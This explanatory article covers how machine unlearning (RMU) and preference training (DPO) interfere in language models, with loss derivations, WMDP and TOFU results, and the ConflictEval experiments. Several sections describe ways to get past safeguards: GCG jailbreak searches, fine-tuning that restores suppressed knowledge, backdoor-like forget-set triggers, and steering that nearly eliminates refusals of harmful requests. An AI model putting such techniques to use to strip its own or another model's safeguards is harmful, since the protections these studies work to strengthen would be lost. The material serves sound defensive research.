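# How unlearning hazardous knowledge and preference training can undo each other in language models

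## The two methods and why a developer might use both

Large language models learn from text, and some of what they learn is dangerous, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or how to break into a computer system. Developers have two broad ways to address this after the main training. They can train the model to decline harmful requests, usually by showing it safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt and making the safe ones more likely. They can also use machine unlearning, a family of techniques meant to remove the knowledge itself while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

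A developer can use both methods on the same model, one after the other. But each round of training changes weights that the previous round set, so a model trained with both does not automatically have both protections. The most direct evidence comes from *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested a common preference method and a common unlearning method in both orders on six models. In some cases, the later method damaged the effects of the earlier one. This evidence is thin because each combination was trained only once, and the models had to forget facts about invented authors rather than hazardous knowledge.

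The preference method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). They act on a model in quite different places, and understanding how they could interfere requires a rough idea of its internal structure.

### Activations and feature directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers (around thirty of them in a model with seven billion parameters). Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. If $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, then

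$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately, and many researchers think it holds much of a model's factual knowledge. Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so layer 20 can still use what layer 7 added unless a layer in between cancels it.

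An activation in a model of this size often has 4,096 entries, and a single entry rarely means much by itself. Directions through the space are more informative. Take refusal. Feed a model a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, record the activation at the last token of each prompt, average each group, and subtract:

$$d_\ell = \text{mean}(h_\ell \text{ on harmful requests}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \text{ on harmless requests}).$$

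Meng and colleagues use this procedure to compute their safety direction. Scaling the result to length one gives a candidate feature direction, and the dot product of any activation with it measures how far that activation lies along the direction.

A difference of averages is weak evidence that the direction governs refusal, since harmful and harmless requests also differ in vocabulary and topic. A better test is to change the activations while the model is running. If the direction governs refusal, adding a multiple of it should make the model start to refuse harmless requests too, and subtracting it should weaken refusals. *Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal, truthfulness and sentiment among the concepts that earlier researchers have represented with a single direction and controlled in this way.

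### RMU: scrambling the activations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed RMU to work directly on activations. It starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. The training text includes a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything else. The developer draws a random unit vector $u$ and keeps it fixed for the whole run.

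For each token $t$ in a forget text $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens, training pulls the activation towards the point $c \cdot u$, where $c$ is a number that the developer picks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert h_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2\right].$$

This loss is the squared distance to the target, averaged over tokens and texts. The target is the same for every token of every forget text, so if training reduced the loss to zero, a paragraph on viral genetics and a paragraph on lab equipment would produce identical activations at that layer, and the layers above could not distinguish them.

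On its own, that loss would wreck the model. The retain loss holds ordinary text in place by measuring how far the training copy has drifted from the frozen one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert h_{\text{updated}}(t) - h_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

and the full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. Li and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ at 350 for the model Yi-34B, which sounds enormous until one looks at the size of the terms. At the first step the two copies are identical and the retain loss is zero. With $c = 300$, their setting for that model, the forget loss starts somewhere near $300^2 = 90{,}000$, if the original activations are short by comparison. The weight $\alpha$ decides how much drift on ordinary text the training will accept in exchange for moving the forget activations.

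RMU changes only a small part of the model. Li and colleagues compute both losses at one layer $\ell$ and update only the MLP weights in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. For Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, $\ell$ is 7, so every layer above the seventh keeps its original weights. Training is also short, and the search for good settings covered runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates.

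An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a "novice-like" direction, which was meant to make the model behave as if it knew less. After further experiments, Li and colleagues concluded that the direction had not helped. The gain came from making the activations larger, apparently because later layers cannot process unusually large activations from early ones. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same magnitude.

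The choice of length therefore matters. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that RMU can fail when the original activations are already longer than the target. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant called AdapRMU, which fixes this by setting $c$ according to the length of the activations on the forget text.

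When RMU is combined with other methods, the direction of $u$ matters more than Li and colleagues' account suggests, because $u$ could line up with a direction that some other behaviour depends on. Huu-Tien and colleagues prove that this is unlikely for a vector drawn uniformly from all directions. With 4,096 entries, their bound puts the chance of an overlap above 0.1 (where 1 means parallel) at less than three in a billion. The bound does not strictly cover RMU as published, because Li and colleagues draw every entry of $u$ between 0 and 1. With no negative entries, any two vectors made this way have an overlap of about 0.75. However, $u$ would still be close to perpendicular to a feature direction whose positive and negative entries roughly balance.

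When the target vector aligns with a concept, unlearning has effects well outside the forget set. Huu-Tien and colleagues used a variant of RMU that adds the target vector to the original activation, and compared a random vector with a direction for truthfulness. Both versions unlearned on Zephyr-7B, where accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6% with the random vector and to 28.2% with the truthfulness direction. But the truthfulness direction also raised the score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 55.0 to 62.3, while the random vector raised it only to 55.9.

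### DPO: shifting the odds between answers

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, never looks at activations. Its data are triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For safety training the preferred answer follows the developer's safety rules and the rejected one contains unsafe content. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

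Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to the same answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

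Each fraction divides an answer's current probability by its probability before training. At the start both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the safe answer by 10 and lowers that of the unsafe answer by 10, with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket equals 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probability changes, so it can fall even when the safe answer becomes less likely, as long as the unsafe answer's log-probability falls further.

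The reference model has two functions in the DPO loss. It corrects for some answers being more likely than others before training (a short stock refusal compared with a long explanation, for example), so the loss depends only on changes from the reference. It also limits how far training moves the model. Once the model favors the preferred answer much more strongly than the reference does, $\sigma$ is close to 1, the loss is nearly flat, and further training barely changes the weights. A larger $\beta$ makes this happen sooner and keeps the model closer to where it started. The reference is usually a copy of the model at the start of DPO, so when DPO follows RMU, the reference is the unlearned model.

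Negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that Meng and colleagues also tested, keeps just the rejected half of this formula and treats the text to forget as the rejected answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Neither the RMU loss nor the DPO loss has a term for what the other method adjusts. The RMU loss is computed from activations at one layer and doesn't include the model's outputs. The DPO loss is computed from output probabilities, so any internal change that produces the right probabilities lowers it equally well.

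### WMDP and TOFU

Researchers have mostly tested unlearning on two benchmarks that measure rather different things.

Li and colleagues created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing truly dangerous questions would be dangerous, so the question writers aimed at knowledge that immediately precedes, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge. To check that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on those as on the public set, both before and after RMU.

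RMU's forget sets are biology papers and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub, and its retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It never trains on the questions. The table gives Li and colleagues' settings and results, including those on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Layer $\ell$ | $c$ | $\alpha$ | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
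|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Although the overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, scores on virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget sets, fell a long way. A low WMDP score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can pick out a fact, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether the model would give an attacker useful help over a long conversation.

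TOFU, by Maini and colleagues (2024), uses questions and answers about fictitious authors instead of real knowledge. The experimenter first fine-tunes a model on these to ensure it has learned them, then tries to make it forget some. Because no other text mentions these authors, the experimenter knows where the model's knowledge of them came from and what the model was like without it.

That control is also why results on TOFU may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. The model learns TOFU's invented facts in one late round of fine-tuning, and they connect to nothing else it has learned. Knowledge of pathogens comes from many documents read during the main training, and it overlaps with ordinary biology. Barez and colleagues argue that removing specific, identifiable data is more tractable than removing a capability, because a capability can re-form from harmless pieces that the model still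 has. When Meng and colleagues run RMU on TOFU, they learn something about how RMU's kind of update interacts with DPO's, but their results may not predict how the two methods would behave together if the forget set contained real virology.

### Refusing to answer and lacking the knowledge

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so anyone who gets past the refusal can get the knowledge. Li and colleagues showed this with two prompts, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, that the original Yi-34B declined to answer. They attacked it with GCG, an automated search for a string of nonsense tokens that makes a model comply, and got answers within 50 steps. After RMU, the same attack still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end graphics processor. Two prompts are only a demonstration,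 but a second test also suggests that the knowledge is harder to recover after RMU. Simple classifiers applied to the unlearned models' activations picked the right answers to WMDP questions only slightly more often than chance.

Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which edits three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it deletes it. After unlearning a different seven-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, they fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score recovered. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that traces much of RMU's effect to noise that the edited layers inject into the residual stream when hazardous text appears. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) rank unlearning from suppressing a behaviour, through weakening the internal representation behind it, to true forgetting, which would leave a model equivalent to one that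 had never seen the data. None of the three families of methods they review, all of which work mainly on weights and gradients, reaches true forgetting, and they add that benchmarks such as TOFU and WMDP cannot certify it.

RMU probably belongs in the middle of that scale. But unlike refusal training, it offers resistance to people who can send prompts but cannot access the weights.

Refusal training, in turn, covers many requests that RMU can't. Writing a threatening letter or a scam email takes no specialist knowledge, so there is nothing to unlearn. Some knowledge is also too useful to remove. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for WMDP but chose not to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety gain would justify the loss in general ability. When knowledge stays in the model, the developer has to rely on training it to refuse harmful requests. A model that answers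 a forbidden question with a clear refusal is also a better product than one that produces gibberish.

So a developer has good reason to want both methods. However, Barez and colleagues argue that a model may need to understand a danger to recognise it, and that removing the details of security vulnerabilities could leave it unable to spot and avoid them. They give no measurements, but if they are right, unlearning deletes some of the knowledge a model needs to refuse well.

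Developers tend to apply the methods one at a time. Meng and colleagues give the example of a model that a developer has already trained for safety when someone asks for personal data to be removed. New vulnerabilities and new rules also appear after release, and retraining from scratch for each one would be far too expensive. Li and colleagues saw RMU as the last step a company could run before serving its model over the internet, after any other fine-tuning. In most cases, that would put it after preference training.

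### Three ways a pair can fail

Meng and colleagues call it a defence conflict when a later method succeeds at its own task but undoes an earlier one. This is easy to miss, because a developer who has just added unlearning will naturally test the unlearning, find that it worked, and ship the model. To catch the conflict, the developer has to measure the risk that the earlier method addressed again after the new training.

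An earlier method can also make a later one less effective. The existing protection stays intact, but the later method adds less protection than it would have on an untouched model. This could happen when DPO follows RMU. If RMU has turned every activation on some topic into much the same noise, DPO would have little information for linking that topic to a refusal. Barez and colleagues suggest more generally that models put through repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may come to resist further modification, but they cite no experiment. A developer can test for this effect by also running the later method on the original model and comparing the two improvements.

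Both protections can survive training intact and then fail together for the same reason. The case for using both depends on their failing independently. If an attack gets past the refusals one time in ten and, independently, past the unlearning one time in ten, it gets past both one time in a hundred. If a single weakness causes both failures, it gets past both one time in ten. Vulnerability to fine-tuning is the obvious candidate for a shared weakness. Fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity knowledge that RMU had suppressed, and earlier studies cited by Meng and colleagues found that it also weakens refusals, even when the new training data are harmless. In such a case, risk scores taken after each stage of training would look fine, and only an attack on the finished model would expose the problem.

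## How one training update can cancel another inside the model

DPO's loss has no term for activations, but DPO still alters them because it changes the weights that produce them. Suppose DPO works partly by pushing the activations on harmful requests further along a direction that makes the model refuse. If a later method pushes them back, refusals weaken, even if that method's training data has nothing to do with refusing. This is feature cancellation, and Meng and colleagues found signs of it in some of the defence conflicts they examined.

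For RMU, a few lines of algebra show how one training update could cancel another. But the algebra applies only to the texts that RMU trains on, and most of the experiments on other texts measured something other than refusal.

### Moving every activation to one point

Let $v$ be a unit vector along the direction that supports refusal, and let $h$ be a token's activation at the layer where RMU computes its loss. The dot product $h \cdot v$ is the component of the activation along $v$. RMU's forget loss pulls $h$ towards the fixed point $c\,u$. If the activation goes all the way there, it moves by $c\,u - h$, and its component along $v$ changes by

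$$(c\,u - h)\cdot v = c\,(u \cdot v) - h \cdot v .$$

The term $-h \cdot v$ removes the activation's existing component along $v$, and the term $c\,(u \cdot v)$ replaces it with the target's component, which is usually small. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed one averages zero and typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For activations with 2,048 entries, a common width in models of about a billion parameters, that is 0.022. Huu-Tien and colleagues compared random vectors with the directions they had extracted for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, and found that the overlaps clustered around zero. A complete move therefore mainly erases the activation's original component.

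Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful request's activation has a component of 1.0 along the refusal direction $v$ before safety training, and that DPO raises it to 4.0. RMU then uses a target of length 6.5, the setting for Zephyr-7B. The target's component along $v$ is about $6.5 \times 0.022 = 0.14$, so RMU lowers the activation's component from 4.0 to 0.14. This removes 3.86, more than the 3.0 that DPO added, and leaves the component below its original 1.0.

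A longer target has a larger component along $v$. With $c = 300$, the setting for Yi-34B, a dot product of 0.022 gives a component of 6.6, which is larger than the 4.0 in the example and as likely to be negative as positive. But in the Llama and Mistral families, each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before using it, so the share of the activation that lies along $v$ matters more than the raw amount. That share is 2.2% whatever the value of $c$.

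RMU's real $u$ also differs from the idealised one because its entries all lie between 0 and 1. Its expected dot product with $v$ is about 0.87 times the overlap between $v$ and a vector of all ones. If that overlap were 0.1, the target in the example would have a component of roughly 0.56 along $v$ instead of 0.14, but RMU would still remove more than DPO had added.

The weakest assumption is that activations reach the target. Dang, Pham and colleagues make the same assumption when they analyse RMU in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They assume that in a well-unlearned model, the activation of every token in a forget text equals $c\,u$ plus a small random error. They found that RMU has trouble with activations longer than $c$ mainly in the middle and later layers. If an activation covers only half the distance to the target, RMU in the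 example removes 1.93 and leaves about a third of DPO's gain. The whole gain is gone once the activation has covered 78% of the distance.

### When refusal forms in later layers

RMU usually acts on an early layer, layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, but much of the processing that turns a harmful request into a refusal may happen in later layers. If so, there might be little along $v$ to erase at layer 7, though refusal could still fail by a less direct mechanism.

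Write $g$ for the computation that the layers above RMU's target perform. Dang and colleagues approximate what those layers produce on a forget text as

$$g(c\,u + \epsilon) \approx g(c\,u) + J\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small error and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives that describes how $g$ responds to small changes in its input. The first term is the same for every forget text, since $c$ and $u$ are fixed. They use this to explain why the model's next-token scores become uninformative. Applied to a refusal direction in a later layer, the same approximation implies that the component along that direction is nearly constant across forget texts. No term in RMU's loss determines whether that constant is high enough to trigger a refusal. DPO may have taught the upper layers to react to signs of harm, but those signs no longer reach them.

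The analysis may also explain why RMU resists GCG, the automated search for prompts that make a model comply. GCG chooses replacement tokens using the gradient of its loss with respect to the prompt. If the activations at layer 7 are almost the same for every prompt on the topic, that gradient is close to zero and gives the search little guidance. If this explanation is right, the insensitivity to the prompt that hinders GCG would also stop the model from detecting that it should refuse.

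### Prompts outside the forget set

Losing refusals may do little harm on the forget set itself, because a model that produces gibberish when asked how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't need to refuse. The harm would come from prompts outside RMU's training data, such as a request for a scam email, which the model can still answer fluently.

The algebra so far says nothing about those prompts. It describes activations on forget texts, and other prompts change only if the new weights affect them as well. A rough calculation shows when they would. The MLP at each layer turns a token into a vector $a$ of neuron values and then adds $Wa$ to the residual stream, where $W$ is its output matrix. Taking one step of plain gradient descent on the forget loss, and looking only at $W$ in the target layer, gives

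$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_t (c\,u - h_t)\,a_t^{\top},$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the forget texts and $\eta$ is a positive constant that includes the learning rate. A token from some other prompt, with neuron values $a'$, then shifts along $v$ by

$$v \cdot \Delta W a' = \eta \sum_t \big[\,c\,(u \cdot v) - h_t \cdot v\,\big]\,(a_t \cdot a').$$

The term in square brackets is the displacement derived earlier. The factor $a_t \cdot a'$ measures how strongly the two tokens activate the same neurons. The harmful prompt can lose its refusal component this way only if it activates some of the same neurons as the forget texts, and the forget texts have a component along $v$ for RMU to erase.

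That second condition is hard to meet, because biology papers and biographies of invented authors are not requests that a model would refuse. Their activations may have only a small component along $v$, in which case the direct subtraction would be close to zero. The harmful prompt would still receive some of the $c\,u$ that RMU adds, in proportion to the shared neurons, and this could mask the refusal component without removing it.

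The calculation leaves out the two lower layers that RMU also edits, the optimiser's rescaling of updates, and every step after the first. It also leaves out the retain loss, which is zero at the first step and later counteracts the spread, but only on text like that in the retain set.

### Why the order may matter

When RMU runs after DPO, only its retain loss could protect DPO's changes. The usual retain set, Wikitext, contains few if any requests for help with a crime, and no refusals. The loss therefore keeps $h \cdot v$ steady on articles but doesn't penalize changes to it when a user asks for something dangerous. Multiplying the loss by a large retain weight, such as 1,200, keeps activations on Wikipedia text closer to their old values, but this protects refusals only to the extent that they depend on the same neurons.

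When DPO comes second, its gradient limits how far it moves the model. Write $m$ for the margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has favoured the safe answer over the unsafe one. Differentiating the loss with respect to the weights gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

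The two gradients in the inner bracket give the direction of the update, which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the update's strength for each example. It starts at 0.5, when $m = 0$, and falls to 0.12 at $m = 2$ and 0.018 at $m = 4$, by which point DPO has almost stopped training on that example.

RMU's forget loss also flattens as training succeeds, but only when the activation reaches one specified point. DPO's loss flattens for any internal state that yields the right margin, and many of these states leave the forget activations where RMU put them.

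In the earlier example with invented numbers, the order of training matters. After RMU, an activation on a forget text has a component of about 6.5 along $u$. If DPO then pushes this activation by 3.0 along $v$, the component along $u$ changes by only $3.0 \times 0.022 = 0.07$, or about 1%, because $u$ and $v$ are nearly perpendicular. When RMU came second, it erased everything DPO had added. Real DPO updates need not follow a single direction, but the geometry gives some reason to expect more harm when RMU comes second than when DPO does. Meng and colleagues found that outcomes varied with the order of application, but also with the model and the pair of methods.

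Putting DPO second also has a drawback, because the reference model is then the unlearned one. DPO measures its margin relative to that model, so the margin starts at zero however badly the model refuses. Suppose RMU has scrambled a topic so thoroughly that the log-probability of a standard refusal is −300, and DPO raises it to −290 while lowering that of the unsafe answer by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is now 2 and the gradient has shrunk to about a quarter of its initial strength. The DPO loss has fallen substantially, but the model still has practically no chance of producing the refusal, and the user still sees gibberish.

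DPO could also restore the knowledge that RMU suppressed, depending on what its preference data cover. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that later training on text unrelated to the forget set did not restore the forgotten knowledge, while training on closely related text could. Preference data about insults and scams should therefore be less likely to undo the unlearning than preference data with detailed unsafe answers about pathogens. Neither DPO's loss nor RMU's has a term that distinguishes between these two kinds of preference data.

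### RMU's effect on the residual stream

Observations of unlearned models support the claim that RMU moves activations a long way. The analysis that Barez and colleagues cite traced much of RMU's effect to noise in the residual stream. In Zephyr-7B, activations on hazardous prompts resemble the original model's until they reach the edited layers. There the activation vectors abruptly become much longer and change direction, and the disturbance continues through the later layers. Removing the noise restores fluent text but only part of the lost knowledge. Some of the knowledge RMU hides is therefore still intact. The same could be true of refusal behaviour that the noise disrupts, although nobody has measured this.

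Dang and colleagues gave 3,260 WMDP questions to the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, had each generate 30 tokens, and recorded the highest score the model gave any candidate for each next token. The top scores were lower and varied less after RMU. This fits their argument that scrambled activations leave the model with little confidence in any token. A stock refusal is a specific sequence of tokens, so a model in this state would probably struggle to produce one too.

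Updates can undo one another within a single training run, as Huu-Tien and colleagues found with RAd, their name for the variant of RMU that adds $c\,u$ to the original activation. When they kept $u$ fixed throughout, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, but when they drew a new random $u$ at every step, it fell only to 53.1%. They attribute the smaller drop to successive updates that pull in nearly perpendicular directions and cancel. Consistent with this explanation, the activations stayed close to the original ones when $u$ changed (cosine similarity 0.98) but not when it was fixed (0.11).

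In principle, adding a random vector, as RAd does, leaves the refusal component the same size but makes the activation about nine times as long, so the component's share falls to about a ninth (the value of 0.11). RMU's loss instead trains the model to remove the component entirely. Results from RAd are therefore evidence about RMU, but not a direct test of it.

### Forget-set words as triggers

Experiments are needed to determine whether RMU's disturbance reaches prompts outside the forget set. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) approach this question by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. In RMU, the words of the forget set are the triggers, and the misbehaviour is the jump to $c\,u$. The training procedure has the same form as a backdoor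 attack, although the developer does not intend to install one.

They tested the idea on MMLU, an exam covering school and university subjects. In each question, they replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget set. This should not have made the questions harder, since the correct answer was still there. But the RMU model's accuracy dropped, with what they call an accuracy reduction rate of 19.0 compared with the original model. Larger values of $c$ made the problem worse, as their analysis had predicted.

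Preference-based unlearning did even worse. Two versions of DPO that trained the model to answer "I don't know" to forget-set questions had reduction rates of 31.8 and 58.4, so the fragility isn't limited to methods that act on activations. Dang and colleagues could also reduce this fragility by changing only the retain loss. They added small random noise to the target activations on the retain set, which recovered part of the lost accuracy (a recovery rate of 34.2 for RMU).

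These experiments show that RMU's effect can spread to harmless questions that contain a forget-set word. But they measured accuracy, and a model can pick the wrong option in an exam while still refusing to write malware. When the prompts had no planted word, RMU barely changed the model's scores, which went from 38.5 to 38.6 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 45.2 to 45.1 on ToxiGen, a test with toxic statements about social groups. This evidence suggests that RMU might not change how a model responds to a request for a scam email unless the request shares vocabulary with the forget set.

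### Choosing the direction on purpose

The clearest way to test whether moving activations on forget texts can change refusal elsewhere is to replace the random target with the refusal direction. Huu-Tien and colleagues did this on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They extracted a direction that separates harmful requests, taken from a collection called AdvBench, from ordinary harmless instructions, taken from a set called Alpaca. Then they ran unlearning for 500 updates on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts, with the target built from that direction. Finally, they gave the models AdvBench and Alpaca requests that they had held back, none of which were in the forget set.

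One kind of target, RAd with the refusal vector, should make the model refuse more. The other, RAb, subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along that vector, which should make the model refuse less. The refusal score is the percentage of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I'm unable to".

| Model | Variant | Test prompts | Refusal score: original | Random vector | Refusal vector | WMDP (%): random vector | WMDP (%): refusal vector |
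|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RAd | Harmless | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | RAd | Harmless | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 34.0 | 31.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | RAb | Harmful | 90.3 | 82.7 | 49.0 | 52.1 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | RAb | Harmful | 98.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 | 57.5 | 38.4 |

With RAd, Llama refused every harmless request, and with RAb it refused almost no harmful ones, even though the training texts were biology papers and code. This is good evidence that an update fitted to one set of texts can shift refusal on quite different prompts, which the algebra could not show.

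It is weaker evidence that RMU would do the same by accident. Subtracting the refusal component once would erase it, as RMU does in the derivation. Huu-Tien and colleagues subtracted it 40 times in Zephyr and 60 times in Llama, so the component in the target points the opposite way and is dozens of times larger. They also chose the strength of each target by searching over a range of values. The results show how much this kind of training can change refusal when researchers deliberately target it, but erasing the component might have a much smaller effect.

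The random vectors changed the refusal score by 7.6 points at most, but RAb with a random vector also barely unlearned anything. WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.4% to 52.1% for Zephyr and from 58.7% to 57.5% for Llama. Training that has so little effect on its own target is unlikely to damage refusals. RAd with a random vector did unlearn, but Huu-Tien and colleagues report its refusal score only on harmless requests, where the question is whether refusals go up. Their refusal results don't include a test on harmful requests after a random target has succeeded at unlearning, which is the combination that matters most for a developer who has already run DPO.

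The scoring method detects refusals by matching phrases, which adds some uncertainty. It counts gibberish as a failure to refuse, so a drop in the score doesn't always mean the model gave dangerous help. It can also count an ordinary sentence containing "I do not" as a refusal.

Huu-Tien and colleagues tested RMU with a concept vector only for truthfulness, where its effects were mostly smaller than RAd's. Mistral-7B originally scored 42.6 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and 43.7 after RMU with a random vector. With the truthfulness vector, it scored 46.3 after RMU and 49.9 after RAd. This suggests that RMU can also shift behaviour along a chosen direction, but its effect on refusal may not be as large as RAd's.

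Other concepts behaved much like refusal. When the prompt gave only the name of a country, a vector for naming capital cities raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on that task from 24.6% to 69.0%. A vector for French roughly doubled how often French appeared in the model's output. In most of these tests, a random vector had a much smaller effect.

Mistral-7B was an exception. When asked to label film reviews as positive or negative, the original model gave one of the two labels to every positive review. After RAd with a random vector, it gave neither label to 93.2% of them. The same treatment barely changed Zephyr-7B. Film reviews have nothing to do with virology or software exploits, so in at least one model, a random target badly disrupted behaviour unrelated to the forget set, even without a concept vector directing the change.

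## DPO and RMU applied in both orders to six models

To test whether RMU weakens refusals, Meng and colleagues trained six models with DPO and then RMU, and gave them harmful requests after each stage. They also did this with the order reversed, as part of a test suite they call ConflictEval. On Llama-3.2-1B, RMU reversed 31% of the improvement DPO had made. On three of the other models, attacks succeeded less often after RMU than before it.

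### The design of ConflictEval

ConflictEval covers three risks, with two training methods for each: DPO and continuous adversarial training (CAT) for safety, RMU and NPO for privacy, and Unbias and task-vector editing (TV) for fairness. CAT searches for small changes to the model's input vectors that bring out unsafe answers and trains the model to stay safe despite them. RMU and NPO are both meant to make the model forget facts about particular people. Unbias makes the model unlearn stereotypes. TV trains a copy of the model to be more biased, then subtracts a scaled version of the resulting weight change from the original model.

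Meng and colleagues combined each method with the four that address a different risk, which gives 24 ordered pairs and 144 compositions across the six models. The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B (shortened below to Llama-1B, Llama-8B and so on).

*UnlearningSoup* (2026) takes the facts to forget from TOFU, which contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. The starting model, $M_0$, has already learned them. The method applied first turns $M_0$ into $M_1$, and the other turns $M_1$ into $M_2$. DPO made two passes over preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for safety training, and RMU made ten passes over the TOFU forget set. Both used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

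### The two risk scores

The safety score is the share of 404 prompts on which an attack gets the model to give a harmful answer. At $M_0$, attacks succeeded on 57% to 70% of the prompts, depending on the model. DPO alone only lowered Llama-1B's score from 65% to 47%, so RMU had a fairly modest improvement to undo.

The privacy score is extraction strength. *GROM* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, describes this as how much of a supposedly forgotten answer the model can still complete once it has the beginning. The evaluation gives the model a question and the first $k$ tokens of the correct answer, then checks whether the model's top prediction is right for every token that remains. Throughout the check, it supplies the correct earlier tokens even where the model would have guessed wrong, a practice known as teacher forcing. If $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens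 that the model needs, and the answer has $n$ tokens, then

$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

For a 30-token answer, a model that needs no help scores 1, and a model that needs to be given the first 12 tokens scores 0.6. The lowest score in Meng and colleagues' tables is 0.0300, and many compositions score very close to it, so a model that can't complete anything probably scores about 0.03 rather than zero.

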